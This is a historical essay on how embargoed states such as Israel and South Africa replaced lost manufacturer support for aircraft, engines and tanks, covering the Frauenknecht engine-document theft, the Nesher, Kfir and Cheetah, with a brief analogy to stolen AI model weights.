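# How embargoed states rebuild the maintenance and upgrade support they have lost

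## What a manufacturer provides and what an embargo cuts off

An arms embargo is a refusal by one or more governments to let arms, parts or technology reach a state. Some embargoes are legally binding and others are only political commitments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records both kinds in *Arms embargoes*, its archive of multilateral embargoes. The most visible effect of an embargo is that new weapons stop arriving. But weapons last for decades and need parts and upgrades throughout, so the state also begins to lose the use of those it already owns. DeVore's *Armaments After Autonomy* gives two examples. After the 1979 revolution, Iran had grave problems with the serviceability of its American-built aircraft, meaning the share fit for use at a given time. Egypt struggled to keep its Soviet-designed aircraft flying through the 1980s. Both countries had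 quickly found new suppliers, but a new supplier rarely has the drawings for older aircraft that another manufacturer designed.

Embargoed states lose manufacturer support, meaning everything a maker supplies after the sale: parts, overhaul, technical data, engineering advice, safety notices and upgrades. Overhaul means taking a machine or engine apart at a specialised plant, replacing worn parts and certifying it for further use. Technical data are the drawings, tolerances, test procedures and tooling instructions needed to repair or make a part. Israel, South Africa, Iran, Iraq, India, Russia and China have each had to replace some of this support, for aircraft, ships or factory machines.

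The same problem now arises with stolen AI models. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the developer, but does not get safety support, the work the developer does around the model to keep it safe.

### One engine, 1997 to 2016

Engine 690-373 was a General Electric (GE) CF6-80C2B6, a large turbofan that American Airlines flew on its Boeing 767s from April 1998. On 28 October 2016, one of its turbine disks burst during take-off at Chicago O'Hare. *Uncontained Engine Failure and Subsequent Fire* (2018), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traces the engine's history from the furnace where the metal was melted. Air forces have their own rules, but their engines need the same kinds of parts and records, and few military engines have such a complete public history.

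Much of the work on a jet engine is simple. The engine sucks in dirt, grit and sometimes a forgotten tool, so mechanics clean the compressor (the rows of blades that squeeze the incoming air), inspect it with a strong light and smooth out nicks by hand with stones and fine files. *Engine Maintenance & Operation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's training handbook for mechanics, describes the method. A competent air force can do all of this alone, but its mechanics cannot work out for themselves how deep a nick may safely be. The manufacturer sets those limits. A typical table in the chapter permits damage 0.008 inch deep in one zone of a steel blade in the first four rows, and none in the same zone of a titanium blade. A user who owns the manuals keeps them after an embargo begins, but stops receiving corrections.

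Overhaul requires more detailed inspections. American Airlines sent engine 690-373 to its own plant at Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 2007, 2011 and 2013. On the first two visits, mechanics inspected the second-stage disk of the high-pressure turbine, a nickel-alloy wheel of about 153 pounds that carries 74 blades in the hot exhaust gas. They used fluorescent penetrant inspection, in which a glowing liquid seeps into surface cracks and shows up under black light, and eddy current inspection, in which a coil detects how flaws disturb electric currents in the metal. They repaired the bolt holes after the 2007 inspection and found nothing wrong in 2011. In 2013 the mechanics had other work to do and left the turbine rotor assembled.

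The airline owned the plant and employed the mechanics, which suggests that a state with money and trained people can overhaul engines at home, but the instructions came from outside. An FAA order of 2002 required these inspections whenever the disk was fully dismantled. FAA's *Instructions for Continued Airworthiness* (2001) explains that makers decide where to look by reviewing which features of similar parts have failed before, using their own databases and pooled accident records. Fifteen years of data on transport aircraft had shown that bursting disks and similar parts were the leading cause of serious engine-related accidents in turbofans. An air force with a few dozen engines will seldom see enough failures to work out for itself which features to inspect.

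Even a complete set of manuals leaves out a good mechanic's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold through practice and that documents do not carry. The piston-engine part of the FAA's training chapter, for example, describes mechanics checking ball bearings for roughness by eye and "by feel". The maker publishes tolerances, but in many cases the technician has to make the final decision about a part. A beginner can learn from a manual to feel for roughness, but learning what too much of it feels like takes practice, preferably beside somebody who has handled many bearings. An embargo may send those experienced people home.

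Some parts must come out of the engine even if every inspection finds them sound. These are life-limited parts, chiefly disks, hubs and shafts, whose failure could endanger the aircraft. Each has a maximum number of flights, after which the owner must retire it; for the disk in engine 690-373 the limit was 15,000. FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) defines the limit for a rotating part as the minimum number of flights needed to start a crack about 0.030 inch long and 0.015 inch deep. To estimate it, the maker:

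- assumes a flight profile, from engine start through take-off and cruise to shutdown;
- calculates the speeds, pressures and temperatures inside the engine at each point of the flight;
- works out the resulting heat and stress in the part, and compares them with laboratory data on the alloy;
- runs parts and whole engines through repeated cycles on test rigs to check the result.

The regulator may approve a shorter life for an engine disk than the maker calculated. Makers must publish the approved life of every life-limited engine part, under a rule that FAA (2022) reproduces, but the user does not need the calculation behind it and would not normally have it. An embargoed user therefore still knows the approved life but has lost the means of revising it. This matters if its pilots fly the engine harder than the maker assumed, since a different flight profile can shorten the safe life. It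 matters more once the stock of disks runs out, because the state must then either fly past the limit or make its own disks.

Making a disk is difficult even with the drawings. In 1997 a specialist metals company in North Carolina melted the alloy for this one three times, twice in a vacuum, to remove impurities and control the metal's structure. It then turned the bar in a water tank under ultrasonic probes to look for hidden flaws. A Texas company cut the bar into nine pieces and forged them, the German engine maker MTU machined and inspected the disk again, and GE installed it. The FAA expects a maker to keep to this sequence unless engineering approves a change, because melting, forging, machining and even handling can affect how long the part lasts. A copy with the right dimensions can therefore still crack early. Home-made parts elsewhere in the engine can also do harm. The FAA's *LLP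 Influencing Parts Outreach* warns that badly made or badly fitted parts can damage the integrity of a life-limited part.

The disk burst after 10,984 flights, about 4,000 short of its limit. A 57-pound piece cut a fuel line, went through the wing and landed in a warehouse more than half a mile away. The cause was a flaw in the alloy, about 0.15 inch long, that the ultrasonic inspections during manufacture most likely could not detect.

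After the O'Hare engine fire, GE provided the part of manufacturer support that a user is least able to supply alone. GE and its alloy supplier searched their production records for the investigators, as BloombergQuint reported in *Failed GE Jet Engine in O’Hare Fire Had Manufacturing Flaw* (2016). A week after the accident, GE alerted airlines to a small number of parts from the same lot of alloy, and FedEx grounded an aircraft, according to a Reuters report that the consultancy Aerossurance relayed in *Uncontained CF6-80 Failure* (2016). GE later issued a service bulletin calling for regular inspections of turbine disks on some CF6 engines, which FlightGlobal covered in *GE recommends CF6 inspections following uncontained failure*. Operators usually have to follow such a notice from the maker only if the regulator refers to it in an airworthiness directive. An embargoed operator might read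 about such an accident in the newspaper but have no way to find out whether its own disks came from the same lot of alloy.

### The ladder of production and the five stages of recovery

During the Cold War, many economists expected states to gradually become independent of foreign arms suppliers. DeVore describes their idea as a ladder of production, in which a state first maintains imported weapons, then makes foreign designs, and finally develops its own. Ross (1981), in *Arms Production in Developing Countries*, a study for the RAND Corporation, listed more stages. After a period of maintenance, a state assembles weapons from foreign kits, produces components under licence, produces complete weapons, copies or redesigns foreign weapons, and finally creates original designs. Ross counted 15 developing countries that made major weapons in 1960 and 28 in 1980.

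Even states that designed their own weapons did not always become independent. India designed the Marut fighter but powered it with British engines, and Ross wondered whether states were exchanging dependence on finished weapons for dependence on technology. DeVore, writing much later, considers self-sufficiency an illusion for all but the largest states, partly because the cost of weapons grows by 6 to 10 per cent a year. He is more hopeful about upgrades. Many states that could not build a modern fighter can refurbish and improve one they already have, which keeps them from falling behind quickly after a cut-off, though an old design can only be improved so far.

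The lower rungs also assume a willing seller. In Ross's first stage the foreign maker ships the components and trains the workers. An embargoed state has lost that help, and its most urgent problem is the fleet it already owns. Its recovery therefore has stages of its own:

| Stage of recovery | What the state does | What it has to find without the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running | Uses up stocks and practises cannibalisation, stripping parts from some machines to keep others running | Little at first, but the usable fleet shrinks |
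| Overhauled at home | Takes machines apart, restores them and certifies them for further use | Plant, special tools, test equipment, manuals and experienced mechanics |
| Parts made at home | Copies or redesigns the parts that wear out | Materials, drawings or accurate measurements, and proof that the parts last |
| Upgraded | Fits new equipment or software to the old machine | Enough understanding of the design to change it safely, and a test programme |
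| Replaced by an own design | Builds a successor | A full design and test organisation, and often a foreign engine |

A state need not pass through these stages in order. Ross found that different sectors of a country's arms industry were typically at different stages at the same time, and the same can be true of the parts of a single machine. An aircraft's owner, for example, may make the tyres and fit a new radar while still searching abroad for turbine disks.

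Recovery time, the years from the cut-off to a stated stage of recovery, depends heavily on where the count begins. Israel's aircraft industry grew out of a maintenance capability that Ross dates to the 1950s, well before France embargoed the country in 1967. South Africa had fourteen years' warning, because the United Nations called for a voluntary embargo in 1963 (Security Council resolution 181) and made it mandatory only in November 1977 (resolution 418). Counting from 1977 leaves out those years, when the government could train people, buy licences and build up stocks. Such purchases became easier with time. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1991) observed that sales of major weapons increasingly included the technology for making them locally. Counting only from the cut-off makes a state that prepared look faster than it was, so a fair comparison also needs the date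 preparation began.

### What counts as recovery

An embargoed state can get its aircraft flying again through substitution or evasion. Substitution means making at home what the manufacturer used to supply. Evasion means getting it past the embargo, either by smuggling or through an outside helper (a third state, firm or hired expert) that supplies what the embargoed state cannot make. Brzoska and Ohlson (1986), in *Arms Production in the Third World*, identified independence from foreign suppliers as the main motive for building arms industries, yet Brzoska's own chapter on South Africa is titled "Evading the embargo". The two routes can keep the same number of aircraft flying for years, but a state that relies on evasion can lose its supply when a smuggling network collapses or a helper stops helping. Some outside help falls between the two, since a hired engineer who trains local staff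 leaves a skill behind after the contract ends.

A machine that does its job again has regained its performance, but not necessarily its safety. Safety is restored when the people responsible for the machine can find dangerous faults, correct them and protect the crew if they fail. Similarly, the FAA does not consider the ability to produce thrust enough for an engine to be "in a condition for safe operation"; the engine must also meet the FAA's safety requirements despite any wear and damage.

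Engine 690-373 had kept flying with a cracked disk. A growing crack leaves fine marks on the metal, roughly one for each flight. From these marks, the NTSB estimated that the oldest crack it studied had been growing for about 5,700 flights, while GE's highest estimate was about 7,000. Such counts involve judgement, but the disk was last inspected in 2011, only 3,057 flights before the burst, so on either estimate it was already cracked when the mechanics approved it. The cracks were too far below the surface for either inspection method to find.

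Airworthiness checks thus failed in a rich country with the maker's full support. Other safety arrangements limited the harm. All 170 people on board escaped, one with a serious injury. Investigators traced the flaw and called for better inspection methods, and other airlines learned of the danger through fault reporting. In a fighter, the escape system is the ejection seat, whose explosive cartridges age and need replacement even if never fired. An air force under pressure can neglect all these safeguards for years without losing any speed, range or firepower. A high serviceability rate is therefore weak evidence that safety has returned, and accident records and grounding orders are better evidence.

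## Israel after the French embargo of 1967

France was Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft until June 1967. According to the French website Station Haxo, President Charles de Gaulle's government stopped arms deliveries three days before the Six-Day War began. It tightened the embargo in early 1969, after Israeli commandos raided Beirut airport. Britain, Israel's other principal supplier, also imposed an embargo after the 1967 war, according to DeVore. Israel's largest loss was an order for 50 Mirage 5 fighters. The French maker, Dassault, had designed them to Israeli requirements, leaving out the radar and adding fuel for attacks in clear skies. Israel had already paid for them, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, put the sum at $200 million. France kept the aircraft, flew them in its own air force and, according to the official version, refunded the money in 1972.

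Sources disagree about how much manufacturer support Israel lost for the aircraft it already had. Its air force had flown an earlier model, the Mirage III, since 1962. 19FortyFive's *Kfir*, an article on a defence website, claims that France cut off support for this fleet, while Station Haxo claims that the embargo covered whole aircraft but not spare parts. Some French links did survive. After the embargo began, Israel opened a jet engine factory near Jerusalem in partnership with the French company Turbomeca, although it reportedly made only civilian engines. *Dassault Mirage III & Mirage 5/Nesher in Israeli Service* (Baker and Cooper, 2003) lists a two-seat Mirage trainer that reached Israel in 1968. It also reports that in January 1969 the air force decided to rebuild every damaged Mirage III, whatever the cost, because the 50 new aircraft were not coming.

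Israel had been preparing for such a loss for years. In 1955 Britain cancelled a tank order after an Israeli raid on Gaza, and France froze deliveries of tanks and artillery after an attack on Syrian troops. In 1953 the Israeli government had set up Bedek Aviation, which later grew into Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), to overhaul military aircraft. Other workshops had fitted old Sherman tanks with French guns and American diesel engines. Shimon Peres wanted an arms industry that could meet all of Israel's needs, while Yitzhak Rabin thought imports were better value. The embargo settled the argument in Peres's favour for almost twenty years.

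### The engine documents from Switzerland

The Swiss air force also flew Mirages, and Sulzer, an engineering firm in Winterthur, built their Atar engines under a French licence. Alfred Frauenknecht headed a technical department there, and his duties included destroying engine plans after the firm had microfilmed them. According to charges Swiss officials announced in September 1969, he burned waste paper instead and hid the originals in crates. He reportedly first met Israeli agents in the spring of 1968, and that autumn the crates began crossing the Rhine by barge at night, on their way to agents in West Germany.

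Frauenknecht admitted handing over about 200,000 documents. They filled 20 cases and weighed more than two tons, NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans* reported from his trial. They included tooling instructions as well as drawings, and Swiss officials said he had also supplied models, some engine parts and detailed plans of the machines needed to make such parts. This material was far more useful than drawings of the finished engine alone, because it also showed how an existing factory made the engine.

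Israel paid Frauenknecht 860,000 Swiss francs, or $200,000, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor*. (The Reuters report gave 85,000 francs, perhaps because a digit was dropped.) The Swiss arrested him on 23 September 1969 and expelled the Israeli military attaché, Colonel Zvi Alon. At the trial in April 1971, Frauenknecht admitted the facts but denied having broken the law. His lawyer argued that the principle of assisting a person in danger also applied to states. The judges accepted that greed had not driven him, though they thought he had been interested in becoming rich. They convicted him of economic espionage and treason and sentenced him to four and a half years at hard labour, and he lost the money.

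The defence also argued that many countries that flew Mirages or built them under licence already knew what Frauenknecht had sold. This was a weak excuse for theft, but licensing does make an embargo harder to enforce, because each licence puts another set of drawings in a factory outside the maker's direct control. The prosecutor expected the theft to make it very difficult for Switzerland to obtain licences and technical know-how in future.

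### Where the Nesher came from

IAI responded to the embargo with the Nesher, a nearly exact copy of the Mirage 5 with the same type of Atar engine. The Jewish Virtual Library's *IAF Aircraft Inventory* dates its first flight to 21 March 1971 and the first deliveries to May of that year. By February 1974 the air force had received 61. These dates and delivery figures do not establish whether Israel built the aircraft.

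Accounts differ on how Israel obtained the plans for its Mirage copies. In the popular version, they were stolen. The ANU Museum, a museum of Jewish history in Tel Aviv, credits Frauenknecht with the full plans for producing a Mirage 5. This is hard to believe, since his employer, Sulzer, made engines and his trial centred on the Atar engine. The Jewish Virtual Library more plausibly says that Israel acquired the airframe drawings privately from Dassault and used espionage only for the engine. In *Israel's "Young Lion"*, Michel, who was a historian with a US Air Force wing, likewise credits both Dassault and a network of sympathisers. According to the official Israeli account, as summarised in MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), Israel held a complete set of drawings before the embargo began.

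A rival account centres on the American aircraft company North American Rockwell. The aviation writers Dildy and Calcaterra, whose version MiGFlug repeats, describe a licensing arrangement of January 1968 under which Dassault quietly supplied airframe components and the jigs and fixtures that hold them in place during assembly, and shipped the first bare airframes from France. Baker and Cooper go further, claiming that all the Neshers arrived from France in crates and that Israeli technicians assembled them under American supervision. Station Haxo treats a similar story as a persistent rumour, in which engines were assembled in Belgium and American transport aircraft flew the parts to Israel.

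Much of the evidence for French-built aircraft is second-hand. *Mirages I*, a discussion thread on an aviation forum, cites a 2001 magazine interview with Gene Salvay, an American designer whom Rockwell sent to Israel in 1970. Salvay reportedly saw American technicians assembling Mirage 5s at IAI. The thread also mentions a French maker's plate on a Nesher in the Israeli air force museum. IAI reportedly accepts that one aircraft came as a kit, so a single plate does not settle whether others were French-built. The published versions of the claim are also not all independent. *Nesher not Made in Israel*, a post by Gepard on another forum, traces the claim to a 2009 German magazine article, also by Cooper.

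The timetable is a better argument for French help. Before this, IAI's only experience of building jets was reportedly assembling the Magister, a simple French trainer, under licence. Yet it delivered a fighter that could fly at twice the speed of sound less than three years after the first crates left Switzerland. Some histories put the first flight in September 1969, the month of Frauenknecht's arrest, which would have left almost no time to set up a production line from stolen papers. David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, has pointed out, however, that Israeli engineers had worked closely with the French on the Mirage's ground-attack features. A retired IAI executive called the Nesher a "build-to-print" agreement, meaning that IAI had arranged to build the aircraft from another company's drawings.

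Most likely, Dassault helped with the airframe and Frauenknecht's documents helped with the engine. According to one account relayed by 19FortyFive, the Frauenknecht story was partly a cover for the Rockwell deal, but a cover story would hardly have needed two tons of genuine documents. Israel could also use engine data wherever the new airframes came from, because its Mirage IIIs flew on an earlier version of the same engine. It is unclear how many of the 61 airframes IAI made itself. If it made few, the Nesher is mainly an example of evading the embargo, and the four years it took reflect how quickly friends in France and America could arrange a supply.

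### What the documents could not replace

The crates contained most of the information a factory needs about each engine part's shape and the tools for making it. Israel still needed suitable alloys and people skilled in working them. Frauenknecht could not train those people because he worked at Sulzer until his arrest. As a licensee, Sulzer may also have lacked the original designer's stress calculations, which IAI would have needed to set or revise the service life of a copied turbine disk.

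Stolen documents also go out of date, which matters because some faults emerge only in service. In November 1963 an Israeli Mirage crash-landed after its Atar engine cut out. Baker and Cooper report that the investigation blamed a defective gasket in the fuel injectors, which had already caused other losses, four Israeli Mirages in all. The engines were then modified, but the air force never considered them reliable. Drawings showing the gasket's location would not have revealed the defect, which came to light only through crashes. Israel flew its Mirages hard enough to discover some faults itself, but after 1969 it could no longer rely on Sulzer's files for corrections prompted by other countries' accidents.

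Israel did not try to make every safety item itself. According to Station Haxo, the Nesher's ejection seat came from the British company Martin-Baker. Baker and Cooper calculate that Israel lost 16 Neshers between 1971 and 1980, by subtracting the aircraft it sold or preserved from the total. Station Haxo puts losses in the 1973 war alone at about 15. If both figures are right, very few Neshers crashed in peacetime. But neither source lists accidents, and Station Haxo counts ten more Neshers than the other sources do. The figures are too weak to show that the copied aircraft was as safe as the original.

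### The Kfir and its American engine

The Nesher shared the Mirage's faults, and IAI was already working on a successor, the Kfir, which needed more power than the Atar engine could give. Israel considered the British Rolls-Royce Spey and the American General Electric J79, and chose the J79. With its afterburner on, the J79 produced about 17,900 pounds of thrust, roughly a third more than the Atar.

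Supply mattered as much as thrust in the choice of the J79. Israel had begun to receive American F-4 Phantom fighters in 1969, and these used the same engine, so its mechanics had to learn to maintain it in any case. The United States also granted a licence that let Bedek, by then a division of IAI, build the J79 in Israel. The makers of the Atar and the Spey were in countries that had just embargoed Israel. The J79's maker was willing to share its knowledge of the engine, so Israel no longer had to reconstruct such knowledge from stolen papers.

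To fit the new engine, IAI had to modify an aircraft it had not designed. The J79 ran much hotter than the Atar, so IAI widened and shortened the rear fuselage, enlarged the air intakes, added a cooling scoop at the base of the fin and wrapped the engine in a titanium heatshield. The J79 was also heavier, which upset the aircraft's balance. Station Haxo calls the first Kfirs "flying coffins" and reports that IAI had to alter the noses of aircraft it had already delivered and add canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. Other accounts agree that the canards improved the handling but do not describe the early aircraft as dangerous. IAI probably did not do all this alone, since Station Haxo credits Dassault with valuable help. The forum contributors attribute much of the design to Salvay.

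| Date | Step | Time since June 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1968 | Engine documents begin to leave Switzerland | Over 1 year |
| January 1969 | Air force decides to rebuild all damaged Mirage IIIs | 1½ years |
| 1970 | Tests begin on a Mirage III with a J79 engine | About 3 years |
| May 1971 | Air force receives its first Nesher | Nearly 4 years |
| June 1973 | Kfir prototype flies | 6 years |
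| February 1974 | Air force receives its last Nesher | Over 6½ years |
| 1975 | Kfir enters service | About 8 years |

Israel fielded the Kfir, a heavily modified fighter, only eight years after the embargo, but it had been building up its aircraft industry since Bedek was founded in 1953. Counted from then, the Nesher took 18 years and the Kfir 22. The United States also supplied Israel throughout this period, and during the 1973 war it flew in 30,500 tons of weapons, including its latest anti-tank missiles and electronic jamming equipment.

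The Kfir's J79 engine was an American design, so Israel needed the State Department's approval for every Kfir it exported. The Carter administration twice blocked a sale of 24 aircraft to Ecuador, worth about $150 million, before the Reagan administration approved a smaller sale in 1981. Israel later drew on its experience with the Mirage to help South Africa rebuild its own fighters as the Cheetah.

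### Rebuilding tanks

Israel's clearest success came from upgrading weapons it already owned. Between 1968 and 1973 it rebuilt more than 700 Centurion tanks, a British design from the end of the Second World War, with a better gun, engine and fire control system (the equipment that aims the gun). Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were replacing their Centurions with newer models at the time. DeVore considers the rebuilt Centurions a better result than most of Israel's original designs. Israeli companies also brought captured Soviet T-55 tanks up to Western standards and modernised the electronics in French-built fighters.

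Tanks were an easier problem than jet engines because a rebuilt tank that breaks down usually just stops, whereas an engine failure can bring down an aircraft. Israel also had plenty of old hulls and years of practice with the Sherman. Rebuilding old tanks replaced the upgrades that Israel could no longer expect from Britain, without requiring a completely new tank.

Israeli tank crews remained vulnerable despite better guns and engines. On the first day of the 1973 war, one brigade lost all but 14 of its 100 tanks, and Egyptian infantry with guided missiles and rocket launchers did much of the damage. Britain refused to sell Israel Chobham armour, which used ceramic plates and was the most promising protection available. Within two years of the war, Israeli industry had added machine guns and mortars to the tanks so that crews could fire back at missile teams. The main remedy was explosive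 reactive armour, which consists of blocks of explosive between metal plates that disrupt an incoming warhead. The West German researcher Manfred Held patented the idea in 1970 and worked with the Israeli company Rafael to develop it. Israel was stockpiling the armour by 1979 and used it in Lebanon in 1982.

The results suggest that protection improved. In 1982 an anti-tank weapon that hit an Israeli tank was a quarter less likely to penetrate it than in 1973, and each penetration caused half as many casualties. Tank crews' share of all Israeli casualties also fell from 28 to 14 per cent, though that share depends on how each war was fought. Getting from the first heavy losses to a protected fleet in battle had taken nine years and an outside helper. Smaller changes later went much faster. When Hezbollah fighters found a weak point on Israel's newer Merkava tanks in 1997, Israel Military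 Industries designed extra armour for it in under 14 weeks.

### The Lavi and the limits of self-sufficiency

DeVore reports that Israel's arms industry expanded five-fold between 1967 and 1973 and another four-fold between 1974 and 1984. These multiples presumably measure output or sales, because staff increased only from 14,000 to 80,000. The share of the arms procurement budget that went to Israeli companies rose from 20 to 40 per cent. Even at their peak, after years of heavy investment, these companies met only 44 per cent of the country's weapons needs, and Israel bought the rest abroad.

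IAI then tried to design a new fighter, the Lavi. In the mid-1970s Israel had asked to help produce the American F-16, but according to FAS's *Lavi*, the United States worried that Israeli sales would compete with those of the American manufacturer. The Kaiserslautern American's *The Political Lion of Judea* recounts that in February 1980 the Israeli government approved specifications for a cheap, simple ground-attack aircraft, estimated to cost $750 million to develop. Israel planned to build up to 300.

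The Lavi soon became too expensive. By the early 1980s it was consuming 15 per cent of Israel's defence budget and occupying a quarter of its defence industry's workers, despite $550 million in American aid. IAI showed that it could design and build a modern fighter by flying a prototype six years after the programme began, but Israel could not buy enough of them to spread the cost. The government cancelled the Lavi in 1987, and Rashba's *The Lion That Never Roared* notes that only two prototypes remain. Rabin, who had favoured imports in the 1950s and was now defence minister, replaced the Lavi, a new artillery system and a planned warship with cheaper foreign weapons.

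Israel's defence industry shrank to about 49,000 workers in the 1990s. From the late 1980s Israel imported 80 per cent of what its forces needed, and its companies exported about three-quarters of what they made, up from 30 per cent. Planners hoped these export factories would provide spare capacity if another embargo came. But the companies were using more and more foreign components to compete abroad.

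In 2002 Britain, France and Germany restricted defence exports to protest against Israel's reoccupation of the West Bank. These countries supplied less than 17 per cent of Israel's defence imports and no major weapons. Yet production of the Merkava, the tank Israel had designed for itself, stopped because Germany withheld 120 components. A shortage of British motors delayed drone production, and the restrictions also disrupted deliveries of missiles, artillery ammunition and electronic warfare equipment. Israeli planners concluded that they could not count even on weapons made in Israel in a future embargo.

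## South Africa and the rebuilding of its Mirage fighters

South Africa, unlike Israel, had formal notice that an embargo might come. In 1960 police killed anti-apartheid protesters at Sharpeville. The United Nations debates that followed alarmed the government, which began to promote arms manufacturing at home, according to DeVore. The CIA research paper *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989) reports that in 1961 alone, private companies obtained at least 127 licences from Western firms to make military equipment.

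The arms embargo on South Africa tightened in stages. In 1963 the Security Council called for a voluntary embargo, and Britain, which had supplied most of South Africa's weapons, joined in 1964. In 1970 the UN extended the appeal to spare parts, licences and training, but France and Italy went on selling. Resolution 418 of November 1977 required every state to stop supplying arms, spare parts and licences to make or maintain them.

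### Fourteen years of preparation

Atlas Aircraft opened in 1965 to build aircraft for the South African air force. It first built the Impala, an Italian jet trainer, under licence. In the 1970s, South Africa bought seven complete aircraft of a single-seat attack version, and Atlas assembled 15 from kits before building about 78 more. These steps largely followed the ladder of production that economists had imagined, with a willing Italian seller. Atlas also made the Impala's engine, the British-designed Viper, under a licence from Italy.

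In 1968 the government created Armscor, a state-owned company, to oversee arms production. (The CIA's 1989 paper gives the year as 1967.) Armscor began with two factories and soon took control of Atlas. The CIA's *South Africa* (1990) reported that Armscor had over 20,000 employees and $700 million in assets. Private contractors did about three-quarters of the work, while Armscor apparently kept the final assembly of most major weapons. The CIA reported more than 450 contractors in 1989 and over 1,000 ten months later, but the larger number was Armscor's own claim. DeVore reports that the whole industry's workforce grew from 1,000 in 1961 to 130,000 in 1989.

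South African arms production grew fastest in the 1970s. Botha (2003), in *South Africa's Defence Industry*, gives its value in 1985 prices as 26 million rand in 1961, 184 million in 1970 and 1,705 million in 1980. By 1989 it had risen by only another fifth, to 2,056 million. Most of the growth therefore came before the embargo became mandatory or in the three years after.

South Africa also stocked up on imported arms. SIPRI's *South Africa* classifies direct imports as a primary way of obtaining arms until 1977. The last big contract was a $480 million package with France, agreed in 1971, under which Atlas assembled Mirage III and Mirage F1 fighters. Deliveries ended in 1977, the year of Resolution 418. The CIA's 1990 paper estimated that these purchases gave the armed forces 10 to 15 years to develop new weapons before the old ones became obsolete. Counted from 1977, that period would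 end between 1987 and 1992.

### From Mirage III to Cheetah

The air force was already under pressure by the early 1980s, when South Africa was fighting in Angola, whose government had Cuban troops and Soviet aircraft. Angolan MiG-23s flew reconnaissance missions over northern Namibia, then under South African rule, too high and too fast for South African fighters to intercept. This account comes from Bayou Renaissance Man, a blogger who worked on one part of South Africa's fighter programme and has written the most detailed informal history of it. His memories are useful, but he often has to infer what officials kept secret.

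The Mirage F1 was the better aircraft to upgrade, but the air force could not spare any. It had only about forty F1s ready for combat and could replace them only with the older Mirage III, which had a shorter range and a weaker engine. Atlas therefore upgraded the Mirage III. The work was easier because South Africa already had the drawings through its French licences, and Israel had already turned a close relative of the Mirage III into the Kfir. The air force sent two-seat aircraft for conversion first, probably because its front-line squadrons needed them least.

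The upgraded aircraft was the Cheetah. Its conversion involved the following work:

- Workers stripped the aircraft down and replaced all the parts subject to metal fatigue or stress, which in principle returned the airframe to zero flying hours. FlightGlobal's *Cheetah* puts the rebuilt share of the airframe at some 50 per cent.
- They gave the wing a new main spar (the beam that carries most of its load), a drooping leading edge with a notch in it, and new control surfaces.
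- They added canards above the air intakes, small fins on the nose, two more attachment points for weapons and a probe for refuelling in flight.
- They lengthened the nose to hold a new radar and other electronics, and fitted radar-warning receivers, jammers and decoy dispensers.
- In the cockpit they installed a new ejection seat, a display that projects flight data in front of the pilot, and a weapon sight mounted in the helmet.

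Atlas produced three versions for squadron service. It also converted one reconnaissance aircraft, the Cheetah R, which never entered service.

| Version | Number | Origin of the airframes | Engine | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah D, two seats | 16 | South African Mirage IIIs | Mostly Atar 9C at first; ten later received the 9K50 | Unveiled July 1986; all delivered by 1991; retired 2008 |
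| Cheetah E, one seat | 16 | Mostly South African Mirage IIIs | Atar 9C | All delivered by 1991; retired soon afterwards |
| Cheetah C, one seat | 38 | Disputed, probably Israel | Atar 9K50 | Delivered 1993 to 1995; retired 2008 |

The Cheetah's strength was its new electronics, which the blogger judged a match for those of the Soviet fighters in Angola. In the blogger's view, it could not match those fighters' acceleration or top speed because its engines descended from a German design of the Second World War. The Mirage F1 reportedly still had better range and fuel economy than the Cheetah and was easier to handle, and its pilots found it easier to refuel in the air. The canards on the Cheetah D and E were smaller than the Kfir's, reportedly because engineers could not easily strengthen the fuselage around the air intakes to carry larger ones.

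Atlas later tested an improved wing that tightened the aircraft's sustained turn by 14 per cent and let it take off with over half a ton more weight, but reduced its top speed by about 5 per cent. The air force declined to pay for it. The fighting in Angola, which had prompted the Cheetah's development, ended in the late 1980s, and there is no evidence that a Cheetah ever flew an attack there.

### How much came from Israel

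South African officials presented the Cheetah as entirely home-grown, partly to give Israel diplomatic cover. They did the same with other weapons, including the army's standard rifle, which was an Israeli Galil under a South African name. According to the blogger, anyone who publicly contradicted the official version could go to prison. Official claims of self-sufficiency from this period are therefore weak evidence.

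There is strong evidence that Israel helped with the first Cheetahs. The blogger published a photograph, probably from 1984 or 1985, of a half-painted Cheetah D with Israeli air force markings, and he reports that Israel converted this prototype. The D's nose closely resembles the two-seat Kfir's, and FlightGlobal describes the Cheetah as a Kfir derivative. Atlas converted most of the later aircraft in South Africa, with Israeli technical help that decreased as its own staff gained experience. If so, Atlas acquired tacit knowledge as well as parts.

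Atlas contributed work of its own. Military Africa (2018) published photographs of a Cheetah model in a South African wind tunnel and argued that they disproved the belief that the aircraft were Israeli kits. The photographs show that Atlas studied the aircraft's aerodynamics, but not who made the airframes. A reader of the blog wrote that the Cheetah had an extra 58 centimetres of fuselage for electronics, which moved its centre of balance and required different canards from the Kfir's. An aircraft with Israeli systems and a modified shape would fit all of this evidence.

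Israel cancelled its Lavi fighter a year after South Africa unveiled the first Cheetah, so the engineers who lost their jobs do not explain the Cheetah's origin, although they are often credited with it. They may have helped with later conversions and the C version, and South Africa did recruit them for a new fighter. Atlas reportedly offered starting salaries of $7,000 a month in any currency, free housing and free or cheap flights home.

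The origin of the Cheetah C airframes is the hardest to establish. The blogger infers that Israel supplied Kfir airframes for all 38 because South Africa had too few suitable Mirages. Some had reached the end of their fatigue lives, others had crashed, and the first 16 were too short to become Cheetah Cs. The CIA's 1990 paper, written before the Cheetah C existed, supports his claim of a shortage. It lists 56 Mirage IIIs in 1975 and only 45 Mirage IIIs and Cheetahs together in 1989. Since 70 Cheetahs eventually entered squadron service, many of the airframes probably came from abroad, but these figures cannot establish how many did or whether they were Kfirs. According to another unconfirmed report, South Africa bought five of Israel's Neshers for trials.

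South Africa produced the Cheetah partly by replacing lost foreign support with domestic work and partly by evading the embargo, and the balance between the two changed over time. Atlas seems to have done more of the conversion work as the programme went on, but by the C version the airframes probably had to come from abroad.

### The engine South Africa may not have been able to make

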